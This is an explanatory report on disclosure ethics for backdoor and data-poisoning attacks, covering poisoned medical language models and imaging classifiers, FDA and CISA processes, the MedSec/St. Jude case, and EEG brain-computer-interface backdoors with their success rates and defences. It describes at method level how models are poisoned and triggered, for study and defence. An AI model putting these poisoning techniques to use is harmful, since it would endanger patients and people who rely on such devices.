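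Some problems cannot be fixed at this stage. If the team had secretly added poisoned scans to the live dataset, rewriting the statement would not remove the risk to people who had downloaded them. USENIX considers it unethical to foresee a harm, go ahead anyway and then explain how other researchers might avoid it. The reviewer should flag such a paper for the ethics committee and recommend rejection unless the authors can show that the reviewer has the facts wrong.

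The reviewer should explain the concern in words, because the committee can learn little from a score about what to investigate. Hantke and colleagues' interviewees rated written comments to the committee at 4.55 out of 5 for usefulness and numerical ethics scores at 2.55.

### When the reviewer works for the company

Reviewers can also face an ethical problem. Kohno and colleagues (2023), in *Ethical Frameworks and Computer Security Trolley Problems*, consider a reviewer who learns from a confidential submission that a product made by the reviewer's employer is vulnerable.

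Someone who judges actions by their consequences might favour telling the employer, which could then protect its customers sooner. Someone who puts duties first might say that the reviewer must keep their promise of confidentiality. Kohno and colleagues use such cases to help researchers discuss their disagreements, not to settle which approach is right.

Secretly telling the employer could do harm even when judged by its consequences. If researchers expect reviewers to leak, they may wait longer before submitting work on unfixed flaws. The company might also use the early warning to pressure the authors or try to stop publication.

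Conference rules favour confidentiality. IEEE S&P lets committee members share submissions only with outside reviewers the chairs have approved. It also requires members to declare competing interests, which would presumably include working for the company that makes the product. The reviewer should therefore tell the chairs about the connection immediately and ask them to find out whether the authors have contacted the company. If the authors have, there is no dilemma, and if they haven't, the chairs can press them to do so without revealing the paper to the company.

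The case would be much harder if attackers were already using a backdoor in a medical device and the authors refused to warn anyone. The danger to patients could then justify breaking confidentiality. The chairs should still make that decision, since the reviewer's employer has a financial interest in the outcome. To limit the harm to the authors, the chairs could give the company or a coordinator only the details needed to protect patients, not the paper itself.

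## Medical machine learning: patients, manufacturers and regulators

A backdoor in a medical model can injure patients who don't know their hospital uses it. It can also take longer to fix than one in an ordinary product, because the manufacturer may need a regulator's permission to change the device. A clumsy warning can also do harm if it leads people to stop using a device that was helping them.

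According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026), the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has authorised about 1,450 AI-enabled devices. Most are in radiology, cardiology and neurology.

### False medical facts in the training text

In a study published in *Nature Medicine* in January 2025, Alber and colleagues tested how little misinformation could corrupt a medical language model. According to NYU Langone, the hospital system where some of the team work, they simulated an attack on The Pile, a popular collection of training text, by adding false medical articles written by AI. One was a fabricated study about the safety of opening a patient's skull without anaesthesia.

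The misinformation made up 0.001% of the training data, or about one word in 100,000. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* (Artsi, Sorin and colleagues, 2025) reports that harmful answers to adversarial prompts rose by 4.8%, while scores on standard benchmarks did not change. The increase is small, but a developer who relied on those benchmarks would miss it. About 27% of the medical concepts in the dataset came from unmoderated web sources, which would give an attacker many places to put the text.

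This was data poisoning but not strictly a backdoor attack, because it needs no secret trigger. Anyone who asks about the affected subject may get the false answer. Souly and colleagues did not test medical misinformation, but if their later finding about the number of poisoned documents also holds for it, an attacker could corrupt a larger model with an even smaller share of its training data.

Alber and colleagues also offered a defence that compares the medical claims in a model's output with a knowledge graph, a database of established relationships such as which drugs treat which diseases. In a simulation, the check caught 91.9% of the malicious content. It runs almost in real time on consumer-grade hardware. A hospital could use it without knowing whether its model is poisoned or waiting for anyone to retrain it, which strengthens the case for having published the attack. But the check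 works on written claims, so it would not help with a classifier that only labels scans.

A researcher who finds a poisoned medical chatbot may have no device manufacturer to tell. According to the Congressional Research Service, the FDA did not appear to have authorised any device based on generative AI as of June 2026. Some software that advises doctors also falls outside the legal definition of a device. The researcher should first contact the model's developer and any hospital known to use it.

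### Backdoors in clinical models

Many developers of imaging software now start from a medical foundation model, a large model trained on a broad collection of medical data, and adapt it to a particular task. The BAPLe attack interferes with this adaptation, so the attacker does not have to retrain the foundation model or supply much poisoned data. The trigger is an invisible change to the image. *BAPLe++* (2026) reports that the attack succeeded more than 90% of the time on several foundation models and datasets, with no loss of accuracy on clean images.

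*BAPLe++* examines whether a backdoor made for one foundation model also works on another, which the earlier work left open. The answer affects disclosure because hospitals may use different models. If the backdoor transfers, the researchers need to warn people whose models they never attacked.

Clinical language models are vulnerable too. Yang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models*, attacked both open and proprietary models on three medical tasks, using real patient data. In some of the attacks, they fine-tuned the models on poisoned examples. In 2024, *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks* showed that an attacker could insert false medical facts by altering 1.1% of a model's weights, without harming its performance on other biomedical tasks. The attacker needs control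 of the model file, which Mithril Security had when it uploaded PoisonGPT.

These were all experiments, and none is evidence that anyone has attacked a model in clinical use. Such an attack would be hard to recognise, because when a backdoored classifier labels an abnormal scan as normal, the error looks like any other missed diagnosis. A hospital that keeps the original images and a log of the model's outputs could at least search them for a trigger once a researcher reports one.

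### Who can repair the model

A hospital that trained its own classifier can act fastest. It can switch the model off the same day, have radiologists read scans without it, and retrain after removing the poisoned data. But if the hospital started from somebody else's model, retraining on clean local scans may not remove the backdoor. *Exposing Vulnerabilities in Clinical LLMs Through Data Poisoning Attacks* notes that clinical researchers often build on shared language models, and Gu and colleagues' street-sign backdoor still did damage after partial retraining on clean data.

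A hospital that bought its classifier can stop using it or double-check its answers, but normally depends on the vendor to change the model. The vendor also knows which other hospitals have the model.

The maintainer of a shared dataset can clean it but may not know which products used the data. The FDA might know, because its January 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled devices recommends that manufacturers describe where their training data came from, including any existing database they used. A team that finds poisoned data in a public X-ray dataset should therefore consider telling the FDA as well as the maintainer.

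### Retraining a device that the FDA has reviewed

The FDA reviews a device at one point in time and expects it to stay largely the same afterwards. Most AI-enabled devices reached the market through a 510(k) notification, in which the manufacturer shows that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. A significant change to the device can require a new notification.

Retraining a classifier can change its answer for any patient, including those whose scans the backdoor doesn't affect. The maker must therefore show that the repaired model still works before releasing it, and may also have to wait for FDA review. According to the FDA's draft, however, some steps to correct a device's performance need no new submission.

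A manufacturer can avoid some of the delay with a predetermined change control plan. The plan describes the changes the manufacturer expects to make and how it will test them, and the FDA reviews it together with the device. The manufacturer then needs no new marketing application for each change the plan covers, though other changes can still require one (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*). Congress authorised these plans in 2022, and the FDA issued final guidance for AI devices in *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025).

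Suppose the maker of an X-ray classifier has an FDA-authorised plan that lets it retrain the model every six months on scans from five named hospitals. If a researcher reports poisoned scans from one of those hospitals, the maker may be able to delete them, retrain the model and release the new version under the plan. If it has to replace them with scans from a hospital outside the plan, it may need a new submission. A maker without a plan when the report arrives can't write one and use it immediately, because the FDA must authorise it first.

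If the plan's tests measure only accuracy on ordinary scans, they won't show whether retraining removed the backdoor, so the manufacturer also needs the trigger from the researcher's private report.

### Section 524B and the required disclosure plan

Section 524B of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act sets security requirements for "cyber devices", which contain software, can connect to the internet, and have features that could be vulnerable to cybersecurity threats. The FDA's current guidance on premarket submissions, *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2026), counts even a USB port as an ability to connect to the internet.

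The law has applied to new submissions since 29 March 2023. The manufacturer of a cyber device must:

- submit a plan to monitor, identify and address vulnerabilities after the device goes on sale, including procedures for coordinated disclosure;
- maintain processes that give reasonable assurance that the device and related systems are secure, and provide updates and patches;
- provide a software bill of materials, which is an inventory of the software components in the device.

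Manufacturers must fix known, unacceptable vulnerabilities on a regular cycle that they can justify. If a critical vulnerability could cause uncontrolled risk, they must provide a fix as soon as possible, without waiting for the next scheduled update.

The FDA recommends that the plan name the staff responsible, list sources of information about vulnerabilities (including outside researchers), give a timeline for patches and explain how the company will tell customers about them. The maker of a recently authorised device should therefore already have a procedure for handling a researcher's report of a backdoor, unlike many of the AI companies that Piao and colleagues examined.

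Section 524B applies to premarket submissions, so older devices can fall outside it. If the maker of an older device later has to file a submission to release a retrained model, the device must meet the requirements then. This could make a small company slower to retrain its models.

The bill of materials helps less with backdoors than with ordinary software flaws. The FDA defines it as covering software components, so a hospital could use it to find out whether a device contains a vulnerable program, but probably not whether the manufacturer trained the model on poisoned data.

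### Whether poisoned training data counts as a vulnerability

The FDA defines a vulnerability as a weakness in an information system, its security procedures, internal controls, human behaviour or implementation that someone could exploit. A backdoor in a device's model fits this definition. A data-checking procedure that lets an outsider insert poisoned scans arguably fits it too, even if nobody has done so yet.

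The FDA's draft guidance on AI devices lists data poisoning among cyber risks and mentions attackers who "embed backdoors during training". The agency suggests that manufacturers authenticate and clean their data, look for anomalies and use cryptographic hashes to detect changes. It also asks for security tests, including penetration testing and malformed-input testing. Neither of these two tests is likely to find a backdoor unless the tester happens to use the trigger.

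This draft and the 2026 guidance contain recommendations, not binding rules, but FDA reviewers are already asking about the problem. Hogan Lovells' *FDA's Evolving Cybersecurity Expectations for AI/ML submissions* describes a "dramatic increase" in security questions about AI devices, including some about poisoning. The law firm attributes this increase to the draft and to an FDA-recognised report on machine-learning devices from AAMI, a medical-technology standards body.

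It is less clear whether a retrained model counts as a "patch" under section 524B. In a footnote, the FDA describes a qualifying update or patch as an action that modifies device code, so retraining that changes only the weights might not qualify. But the FDA's glossary defines an update as a modification to a device's software, and the definition of software it draws on includes stored data, which could cover weights. The broader reading makes more sense, since otherwise a manufacturer could have a duty to repair the program that runs a model but not the model itself.

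In *Postmarket Management of Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2016), the FDA defines a cybersecurity signal as any information that indicates a possible vulnerability or exploit that could affect a medical device, and lists security researchers as one source of such signals. A general poisoning technique could meet this definition even though it is not a vulnerability in any particular device. A team with a new attack on X-ray classifiers can therefore reasonably ask manufacturers to assess it, even if the team has tested only its own models.

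### The timetable for warnings and fixes

The recommendations in the FDA's 2016 guidance for devices already on the market depend on how dangerous a flaw is. A risk is controlled if the remaining risk of patient harm is acceptably low, and uncontrolled otherwise. The manufacturer considers how likely someone is to exploit the flaw, how that would affect the device and how badly it could injure a patient. The theft of medical records does not count as patient harm for this purpose.

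A backdoor that works only if an attacker can edit scans inside the hospital's network might be a controlled risk. It could become an uncontrolled risk if a researcher published a trigger that anyone could place in view of a scanner.

FDA guidance recommends that when a risk is uncontrolled, the maker tell customers within 30 days of learning about the flaw and provide a fix within 60. These deadlines are not legally binding, but the FDA does not intend to enforce certain reporting requirements against companies that follow its recommendations and actively take part in an organisation that shares information about threats. Researchers should ask whether the maker plans to pass their report to such an organisation, because more people may then learn the details.

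If a team reports a backdoor in an X-ray classifier on 4 January 2027 and the maker judges the risk uncontrolled, customers should hear about it by 3 February and have a fix by 5 March. CERT/CC's usual 45-day disclosure period would end on 18 February, when hospitals would know about the flaw but might still be using the backdoored model. The team would do better to withhold the details until early March, as long as the maker warns its customers on time.

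Retraining may take more than 60 days, especially if it requires a new submission. The FDA's definition of remediation allows safeguards outside the device if they reduce the risk enough. For example, the maker could tell hospitals to have a radiologist read every scan that the classifier calls clear. Hospitals would lose much of the time the classifier saves, but an attacker could no longer hide an abnormal scan just by fooling the model. Under the guidance, a notice is incomplete if it describes the flaw but doesn't give customers a way to reduce the risk to an acceptable level.

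These are American rules, and manufacturers that also sell in the European Union have separate reporting duties there.

### MedSec and St. Jude Medical

In 2016, the security company MedSec believed that attackers could exploit flaws in certain pacemakers, defibrillators and monitoring devices made by St. Jude Medical. It gave the details to Muddy Waters, a short-selling firm, before it told the manufacturer. NetSec.news' *St. Jude Medical Sues Muddy Waters for Disseminating False Information* explains that a short seller borrows shares, sells them, and buys them back more cheaply if the price falls. MedSec had arranged to share in the profits, according to Legal Reader.

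MPR News' *St. Jude sues short-seller over heart device allegations* (2016) reported that Muddy Waters announced its short position on 25 August and that St. Jude's shares fell sharply. Muddy Waters said the devices should be recalled. St. Jude had received no advance notice of the findings, according to MD+DI's *St. Jude Medical Strikes Back* (2016).

St. Jude sued both companies on 7 September, alleging false statements and market manipulation. Its chief executive, Michael Rousseau, said the lawsuit was meant to deter people from trying to profit by frightening patients and bypassing the established channels for security concerns (Asian Hospital & Healthcare Management, 2016). On 30 August, the University of Michigan had called the Muddy Waters report flawed and said its researchers could not find conclusive evidence for the report's claims.

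Muddy Waters maintained that the flaws were real and hired another security expert, who supported MedSec's findings. The FDA later investigated and sent a warning letter about the security concerns to Abbott Laboratories, which had bought St. Jude. Medical Product Outsourcing wrote that the investigation cast doubt on St. Jude's statements.

The FDA's letter suggests that MedSec's concerns had some merit, but it does not justify keeping them from St. Jude. A defender of the short sale could argue that a falling share price gets a company's attention faster than an email, and that the profits pay for research few others would fund. But the short sale also gave MedSec a financial reason to withhold the information from the one company that could repair the devices, because a short sale earns the most when the news is a surprise and the danger looks severe. If MedSec had told St. Jude first,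 the company might have prepared a fix, and the announcement would probably have moved the share price less.

Researchers who distrust a manufacturer can go to the FDA or to a coordinator such as CISA. If they trade on their findings instead, they may lose the protection of the Justice Department's 2022 policy, because they would have difficulty claiming that they used the results primarily to improve safety.

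The same tactic would work against a listed company that sells a radiology model, and investors who lacked the trigger would find the claim even harder to check. A team that reports a medical backdoor should tell the manufacturer about any financial interest in the outcome and state it in the paper.

### When the warning itself harms patients

Rousseau had an obvious interest in portraying the disclosure as harmful, but a warning about a real flaw can still hurt patients. Someone who has a defibrillator switched off gives up protection against a dangerous heart rhythm to avoid an attack that may never come. Removing an implant can also require surgery. A hospital can switch off an X-ray classifier much more easily, but its patients still lose any benefit it provided.

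The details of a disclosure can change the right response. In a hypothetical case, a classifier helps a group of hospitals find 40 cancers a year that their radiologists would otherwise miss. A researcher reports a backdoor, and the vendor needs three months to retrain the model. If the hospitals stop using the classifier during that time, they can expect to miss about 10 more cancers.

If the hospitals keep using the classifier, the danger depends on whether an attacker can set off the backdoor. Assume that a successful attack would hide 100 cancers. While the trigger is private, the chance of an attack during those three months might be 1%, so the expected number of missed cancers is one, and the hospitals should keep the classifier running. If the researcher publishes the trigger and the chance rises to 20%, the expected number is 20, and the hospitals should switch the classifier off,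 which leads to 10 missed cancers. Early publication therefore adds about nine expected missed cancers, and patients are harmed even if no attack ever happens because the classifier is off.

The calculation leaves out safeguards, which may be better than either choice. If radiologists double-check the scans the model marks as clear, the hospitals could keep much of the model's benefit while making an attack less likely to succeed. That is a good reason to work out a safeguard with the manufacturer and some clinicians before any public announcement.

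The danger of frightening patients is not a good reason to keep cybersecurity risks secret permanently. Manufacturers can exaggerate this danger to avoid embarrassment, and patients cannot weigh a risk they haven't been told about. The FDA recommends that consent forms for trials of experimental devices include cybersecurity risks, so it already expects some patients to consider them.

The order in which people are warned and the wording of the warning can prevent some of the harm. Doctors should hear before their patients, because frightened patients will ask them what to do. The public notice should identify the affected versions and state whether there is evidence of an attack and whether patients should keep using the device in the meantime. If it is safest to leave an implant on until the next appointment, the notice should give this advice in its first sentence, before any description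 of the attack.

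## What backdoor experiments on EEG systems have shown

A brain-computer interface (BCI) turns brain signals into commands for a device, such as a wheelchair or a program that spells out words. Many BCIs use an electroencephalogram (EEG), a recording of the brain's electrical activity from the scalp, because it is inexpensive and needs no surgery. Researchers have planted backdoors in EEG-based BCIs since 2020, often with attack success rates above 90%. Almost all of these experiments used stored recordings, so they show that a BCI can learn a backdoor, but not how easily an attacker could use it against someone wearing the device.

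### From recording to command

A BCI works in a loop. Electrodes on the scalp pick up the signal. Software filters out some of the noise and cuts the signal into pieces called trials, typically one to four seconds long. A decoder, often a small neural network, classifies each trial, and the device carries out the matching command. The user sees the result and can try again if it is wrong.

The main experiments used three kinds of brain signal:

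- **Motor imagery:** the user imagines moving a hand or foot, and the decoder works out which.
- **P300:** the brain responds about a third of a second after something the user is waiting for appears. A spelling program can flash letters in turn and pick the one that produces this response.
- **Error response:** the brain reacts when the user notices that the BCI has made a mistake, which could help the BCI correct itself.

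Brain signals differ between people, and even between one person's sessions, so a new user normally has to record labelled examples in a calibration session. Jiang, Meng and colleagues (2023), in *Active Poisoning*, describe calibration as time-consuming and unpleasant for users. Developers can shorten or sometimes eliminate it with transfer learning, which statistically adjusts other people's recordings to resemble the new user's.

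A BCI developer may train the decoder on a shared dataset, download a decoder that someone else has trained, or use strangers' recordings to shorten calibration. An attacker could poison any of these, and the poison would be hard to spot. Meng, Jiang and colleagues (2023) point out in *EEG-Based Brain–Computer Interfaces are Vulnerable to Backdoor Attacks* that people can't easily tell by eye whether an EEG signal is valid, and rarely look at the raw signals anyway.

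### The first EEG backdoors

The earliest version of that study, *EEG-Based Brain-Computer Interfaces Are Vulnerable to Backdoor Attacks* (Meng, Huang and colleagues, 2020), was the first to report a poisoning attack on a BCI. The attacker had to get poisoned trials into the training data, either by working on the project or by publishing a dataset for others to download, and then add the trigger to a user's brain signal while the BCI was running. The attacker needed to know basic facts about the recordings, such as their format, but did not need to see the rest of the training data or know exactly when a trial began. Earlier attacks, which altered the signal without poisoning the training data, generally required the attacker to know that timing.

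Meng and colleagues used three public datasets and added poisoned trials equal to about 10% of the training data. These are the 2020 results for EEGNet, a small neural network designed for EEG, with the strongest trigger they tried:

| Dataset | People | Clean accuracy without a backdoor | Clean accuracy with a backdoor | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error response | 16 | 64.8% | 65.3% | 90.8% |
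| Motor imagery | 14 | 62.9% | 62.1% | 86.6% |
| P300 | 8 | 66.8% | 66.5% | 98.4% |

The accuracies are low partly because the team tested each decoder on someone whose recordings were not in its training data. In decoders without a backdoor, the same trigger produced the attacker's answer less than 9% of the time.

The backdoor was not always well hidden. With the weakest trigger on the P300 data, EEGNet's clean accuracy fell from 66.7% to 56.3%, and the attack worked less than 6% of the time. A developer who compared that decoder with one trained without the backdoor would probably have noticed a problem.

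For the 2023 version, Meng and colleagues halved the poisoning rate to 5% and used a different motor-imagery dataset. On the P300 data, poisoned trials equal to only 1% of the training set, or about 73 trials, gave an average attack success rate of 80%. The other two datasets needed about 4% to reach 60%. The team did not test whether 73 trials would still be enough in a much larger dataset. Souly and colleagues later ran that kind of test for language models, using poisoned documents.

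They also put several triggers into one decoder, each for a different answer. If a BCI controlled a wheelchair, such a backdoor might let an attacker choose the wheelchair's direction instead of always forcing the same movement. The team also warned that a person with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that gradually paralyses the body, might lose their only means of communication if a spelling program kept producing the wrong letters, and that doctors who use EEG to look for signs of awareness in an unresponsive patient might reach the wrong diagnosis.

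### Poison in other people's recordings

Jiang and colleagues studied backdoor attacks through transfer learning. In their scenario, an attacker publishes poisoned EEG recordings, and an unsuspecting developer combines them with a new user's data. They tested three neural networks on four public datasets, treating each person in turn as the new user and everyone else as the source of the shared recordings. They poisoned 5% of the shared data, selecting either random trials or those most likely to make the backdoor work.

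The table gives averages across the four datasets. The last two columns use one of the two most effective ways of choosing trials.

| Network | Clean accuracy without a backdoor | Attack success, random trials | Attack success, chosen trials | Clean accuracy, chosen trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EEGNet | 66.7% | 82.8% | 92.7% | 67.5% |
| DeepCNN | 67.6% | 68.1% | 88.9% | 68.4% |
| ShallowCNN | 66.3% | 27.0% | 62.3% | 65.9% |

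An attacker could sometimes control the decoder more reliably than the user could. In one P300 test, EEGNet output the attacker's chosen class on 94.3% of trials with the trigger, but its accuracy on trials without the trigger was only 61.4%, where chance was 50%. A user accustomed to so many errors might not suspect an attack.

The attack was much weaker when the shared recordings came from a partly different task. In one test, the recordings covered left- and right-hand movements, while the new user imagined moving their right hand or tongue. No attack succeeded more than 29.1% of the time, even with 20% of the data poisoned.

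Researchers have since tried other kinds of trigger. *Adversarial Filtering Based Evasion and Backdoor Attacks to EEG-Based Brain-Computer Interfaces* (2024), by Meng and others, attacked BCIs by filtering the brain signal, with and without a backdoor. *Spatialspectral-Backdoor* (2025), by Li, Huang and colleagues, placed a trigger in the signal's frequencies and chose the electrodes most sensitive to the task. They reported an average attack success rate of 97.12% and a clean accuracy of 85.16% on public data from BCI competitions.

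### How well defences work

The most convenient defence is to calibrate the decoder on the user's own clean data. Meng and colleagues found that this made their backdoored decoders more accurate and less vulnerable, but did not fully block the attack. They also tried randomly switching off a tenth of the activity in each layer of the network, which weakened the backdoor but slightly reduced accuracy.

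Jiang and colleagues retrained the whole decoder on labelled data from 20% of the new user's trials. This lowered the average success rate of the chosen-trial attack in the table from 92.7% to 68.7% for EEGNet and from 88.9% to 43.7% for DeepCNN. The benefit varied greatly between datasets. The success rate of one of their attacks on EEGNet fell from 94.3% to 21.2% on the P300 data, but only from 99.1% to 90.6% on one of the motor-imagery datasets.

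Transfer learning is convenient but less secure, because it lets in strangers' recordings and removes some or all of the calibration that would have weakened a backdoor. A developer who uses public recordings should probably keep a short calibration session even if the decoder seems accurate without one. Adding altered copies of the training data, a common way to make a decoder more robust, generally gave no significant protection against backdoors.

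For motor imagery, a simpler decoder may be a better defence. When Jiang and colleagues attacked an older type of classifier on their two motor-imagery datasets, the success rate never exceeded 0.4%. On one of those datasets, the older classifier was also more accurate before any poisoning, at 79.5% compared with 63.8% to 66.9% for the neural networks. But the chosen poison still cut the older classifier's accuracy on that dataset by about 7 to 14 percentage points.

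This resistance may not last, since nobody had designed the attack for that classifier. A similar classifier in the 2020 experiments gave the attacker's answer up to 37.5% of the time in the main test. Older methods also did not help with P300 signals, where even randomly placed poison succeeded 91.8% of the time.

The best results come from pruning, which removes the parts of a network that contribute most to a backdoor. Li, Yang and colleagues, in *Multi-Scale Shapley Adaptation Pruning*, find those parts using the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing credit among members of a team. If v(S) is the attack success rate with only the parts in set S working, then part i adds

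v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S).

A part's Shapley value is the average amount it adds to the attack success rate over every order in which the parts could join. Suppose part A alone gives a success rate of 60%, part B alone gives 10%, both together give 90% and neither gives 0%. A adds 60 points if it joins first and 80 if it joins second, an average of 70. B adds 10 or 30, an average of 20, so the defender should prune A first.

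Scoring every neuron would take far too long, so Li and colleagues scored 4 large regions of the network and 16 smaller ones. They combined these scores with the strength of each connection, removed the connections with the highest combined values, and retrained the remaining network. If the outcome wasn't good enough, they pruned more.

On one BCI competition dataset, pruning cut the attack success rate for EEGNet from 91.72% to 6.89%, while clean accuracy fell from 89.54% to 86.27%. After ordinary retraining, the attack still succeeded 63.15% of the time. Across 12 combinations of network and dataset, pruning reduced the success rate to between 5% and 9%.

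A different network on the same dataset lost much more accuracy, falling almost 17 percentage points from 85.27% to 68.47%. When the researchers poisoned 20% of the data with another type of trigger, the attack on EEGNet still succeeded 29.49% of the time after pruning. The dataset behind the best-known figures contains only 210 trials from one person, so EEGNet's small loss of accuracy amounts to about seven trials.

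A more serious limitation is that the method needs examples containing the trigger, because it measures how much each part contributes to the attack, so it is most useful after a researcher has privately reported the trigger.

### Recorded signals and working devices

Meng, Jiang, Li and their colleagues all ran their backdoor experiments on recorded data, adding the trigger by computer so they could control its strength precisely. In real use, the trigger would have to reach the decoder through loose electrodes, the user's movements and the device's electronics. Meng and colleagues suggested that an attacker could deliver the trigger with electrical interference near the electrodes, but left this for future work.

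Recordings also leave out the user's reaction. A person who sees a wheelchair turn the wrong way may try to stop it. A spelling program may also combine several brain responses before it chooses a letter. A 95% success rate on single trials therefore doesn't mean that an attacker could make a device do something dangerous 95% of the time. The actual rate could be higher or lower, depending on how many wrong answers the device needs before it acts.

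In *Brain-Hack*, Armengol-Urpi, Kovacs and Sarma (2023) used radio signals to inject false brain waves into an EEG device from a distance. They believed this was the first remote attack on such a device at the physical level. The attack did not use a backdoor, but it makes it more plausible that someone could deliver a backdoor trigger without touching the user.

### NERVE

The most recent work is a September 2026 preprint by Zahra Tarkhani and colleagues on NERVE, an acronym for five types of attack on AI-powered BCIs. *Hitting a NERVE with attacks on AI-powered brain-computer interfaces*, by team member Madhavapeddy (2026), describes them: forging brain signals, shifting their timing, replaying recorded ones, exploiting weaknesses in wireless links and software, and embedding backdoors. The backdoor triggers resemble ordinary noise in an EEG, such as the effect of a blink.

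The team built a framework called EEGle to look for these weaknesses and found 17 new attacks with it. They also took over a BCI game from CYBATHLON 2024, a competition for people who use assistive technology. They hijacked all three of the game's tasks in about 8 seconds. The tasks were moving a cursor, steering a wheelchair and using a robotic arm to operate an ice machine, where a wrong classification could tip over the arm.

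The team took over the game with replayed and forged signals, so the demonstration is not evidence about backdoors, though it is stronger evidence of practical danger than another test on stored recordings. Madhavapeddy does not say whether anyone was wearing a headset during the demonstration. An attacker who can already send false signals to a BCI may have little need for a backdoor. A backdoor would be more useful to someone who can poison a dataset in advance but has only a brief or limited opportunity to interfere with the device later.

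Madhavapeddy writes that attackers no longer need expertise in neuroscience to forge a realistic motor-imagery signal, because large language models can supply the details. This probably matters less for backdoors, since the attackers in the 2020 experiments needed few facts about the recordings. Their main difficulty was getting access to the training data and later to the user's signal, and a language model cannot provide that access by itself.

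Madhavapeddy knows of no published protection against some of the NERVE attacks, including those that shift a signal's timing. In 2022 the group proposed a method that restricts how data can move through a BCI's software, but it covers only the software side of the problem.

### What the researchers reported about disclosure

The table records what the authors state about ethics, notification, code and defences. It leaves out *Spatialspectral-Backdoor*, the filtering study and *Brain-Hack*, which did not involve a backdoor. The NERVE entries cover only Madhavapeddy's blog post, not the preprint.

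| Work | Ethics statement | Anyone notified | Code released | Defence offered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meng and colleagues, 2020 | None | None stated | No link | Left to future work |
| Meng and colleagues, 2023 | None | None stated | No link | Two existing methods, partly effective |
| Jiang and colleagues | None | None stated | No link | Retraining, partly effective |
| Li and colleagues, pruning | University committee approved the research | None stated | No link | New pruning method |
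| Madhavapeddy's post on NERVE | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Release of EEGle not mentioned | Describes gaps and a partial defence |

As with Lent and colleagues' survey, the teams may have taken steps on ethics or disclosure that they did not report, and a blog post is unlikely to include an ethics statement. The teams that used only public recordings and research networks had no vulnerable product to report, and the volunteers who supplied the recordings faced little new risk.

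The researchers who ran these EEG experiments still had people to warn. Distributors of EEG recordings could have published digital fingerprints of the files, as the maintainers of several image datasets did after hearing from Carlini and colleagues. Companies that use outside recordings to shorten calibration could have kept a longer calibration session for each user.

Meng and colleagues state in both versions of their study that their goal was to improve the security of BCIs, not to damage them. This statement explains their motives but doesn't identify who might misuse the attack or describe what they did about that risk. The only authors in the table who mention ethics approval were working on a defence, and they don't say what the committee considered.

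### Should the NERVE team release EEGle?

The best reason to release EEGle is that BCI makers could test their own products with it. In 2022, Tarkhani, Madhavapeddy and others found more than 300 vulnerabilities in consumer headset software, and a small company may not have the staff to look for such flaws itself. Researchers also need working attacks to develop the missing defences. If language models already make some of these attacks easy, withholding the framework may do little to stop a capable attacker.

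On the other hand, a ready-made tool helps people who could not assemble the attacks themselves, even with a language model's advice. Some might use it on a headset that its maker has not fixed or no longer supports. The victims could include people who depend on a BCI to move or communicate and cannot easily switch to another device. If an attack has no published defence, even a maker that responds quickly may have no complete fix.

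Any EEGle tools that test a decoder on recorded signals would help defenders without giving an attacker access to anyone's headset, so the team could reasonably publish them now. The parts that attack wireless links or software in products people currently use are more dangerous. The team should give those to the affected makers first, and release them more widely once the makers have had time to repair the products or warn their customers.

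## Disclosing a backdoor in a neural-signal system: a worked case

In August 2026, CISA published advisories on flaws in two devices that electrically stimulate the nervous system. The researcher A.C. Buglione had reported both. One maker had already released a fix, while the other had not replied to CISA. The flaws were in ordinary software and did not involve a backdoor in a trained model, but these cases are the closest real examples of how a report of such a backdoor would be handled.

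### Two advisories in one week

The Flow Neuroscience FL-100 is an electrical brain stimulator for treating depression. Every unit accepted the same undocumented built-in credential, in effect a master password. Anyone within Bluetooth range could use it to change the stimulation and override the safety limits. Blue Goat Cyber's *Flow Neuroscience FL-100* reproduces CISA's advisory of 13 August on the flaw, CVE-2026-18164. CISA rated the flaw high in severity, at 8.1 out of 10 on version 3.1 of the standard CVSS scale and 7.2 on version 4.0. It told users to install the latest firmware through the Flow app, and knew of no attacks.

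OffSeq's *CVE-2026-18164* (2026) dates the fix to July, so users could protect themselves before the flaw became public. As of mid-November, OffSeq had no record of an attack. The FDA's *Premarket Approval (PMA)* database shows that Flow applied for approval in August 2023 and received it in December 2025. Section 524B therefore presumably required Flow to give the FDA a plan for handling outside reports. The shared credential apparently passed the same review.

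The other device, made by Pulsetto, stimulates the vagus nerve, which connects the brain to the heart and other organs. According to Lutra Security's *Pulsetto Vagus Nerve Stimulator Hidden Functionality* (2026), it executed several hidden Bluetooth commands without checking who had sent them. An attacker could use them to disable electrical safety mechanisms or change the stimulation, according to the CISA summary in viry.cz's *CVE-2026-18844*. The flaw affected every version and received the same two scores as Flow's. When CISA published on 11 August, Pulsetto had not responded to CISA's requests to work on the problem, so CISA could only give users the company's email address. OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-18844* (2026), which records changes up to 8 September, lists no fix.

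A coordinator can therefore warn the public without the maker's help, but it can't repair the device. Its warning may also be hard for patients to use. Apart from the firmware update, most of CISA's advice to FL-100 users was standard text for industrial systems, such as putting control networks behind firewalls, which is little help to someone treating depression at home. The severity code in the official database entry, NVD's *CVE-2026-18164 Detail* (2026), records a high impact on confidentiality and none on integrity, although the flaw lets an attacker change the stimulation. CISA's advisory reverses these ratings. A hospital that automatically sorts flaws by the NVD code could mistake a danger to patients for a privacy problem.

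A researcher could report a backdoored decoder to CISA in the same way, but fixing it and identifying the affected products would be harder. Flow could fix its flaw with a firmware update, whereas the decoder's maker would probably have to retrain it. CISA also could not list the affected products until someone worked out which ones had used the poisoned recordings.

### What is particular to neural systems

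Attackers can also take over insulin pumps and pacemakers, but in *Cyber Risks to Next-Gen Brain-Computer Interfaces*, Schroder, Sirbu and colleagues (2025) identify four dangers they consider unique to BCIs: unwanted movement, unwanted brain stimulation, false vision and false speech. The harm depends on what the BCI controls. In the radio-signal experiments by Armengol-Urpi and colleagues, the same kind of attack made a spelling program type any chosen character, crashed a drone and made a meditation headset report a false mental state.

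False speech may be the hardest error to notice. If a spelling program types "yes" when its user meant "no", a carer may act on the answer, and the user may have no other way to object. Switching the program off would prevent this but also leave the user unable to communicate.

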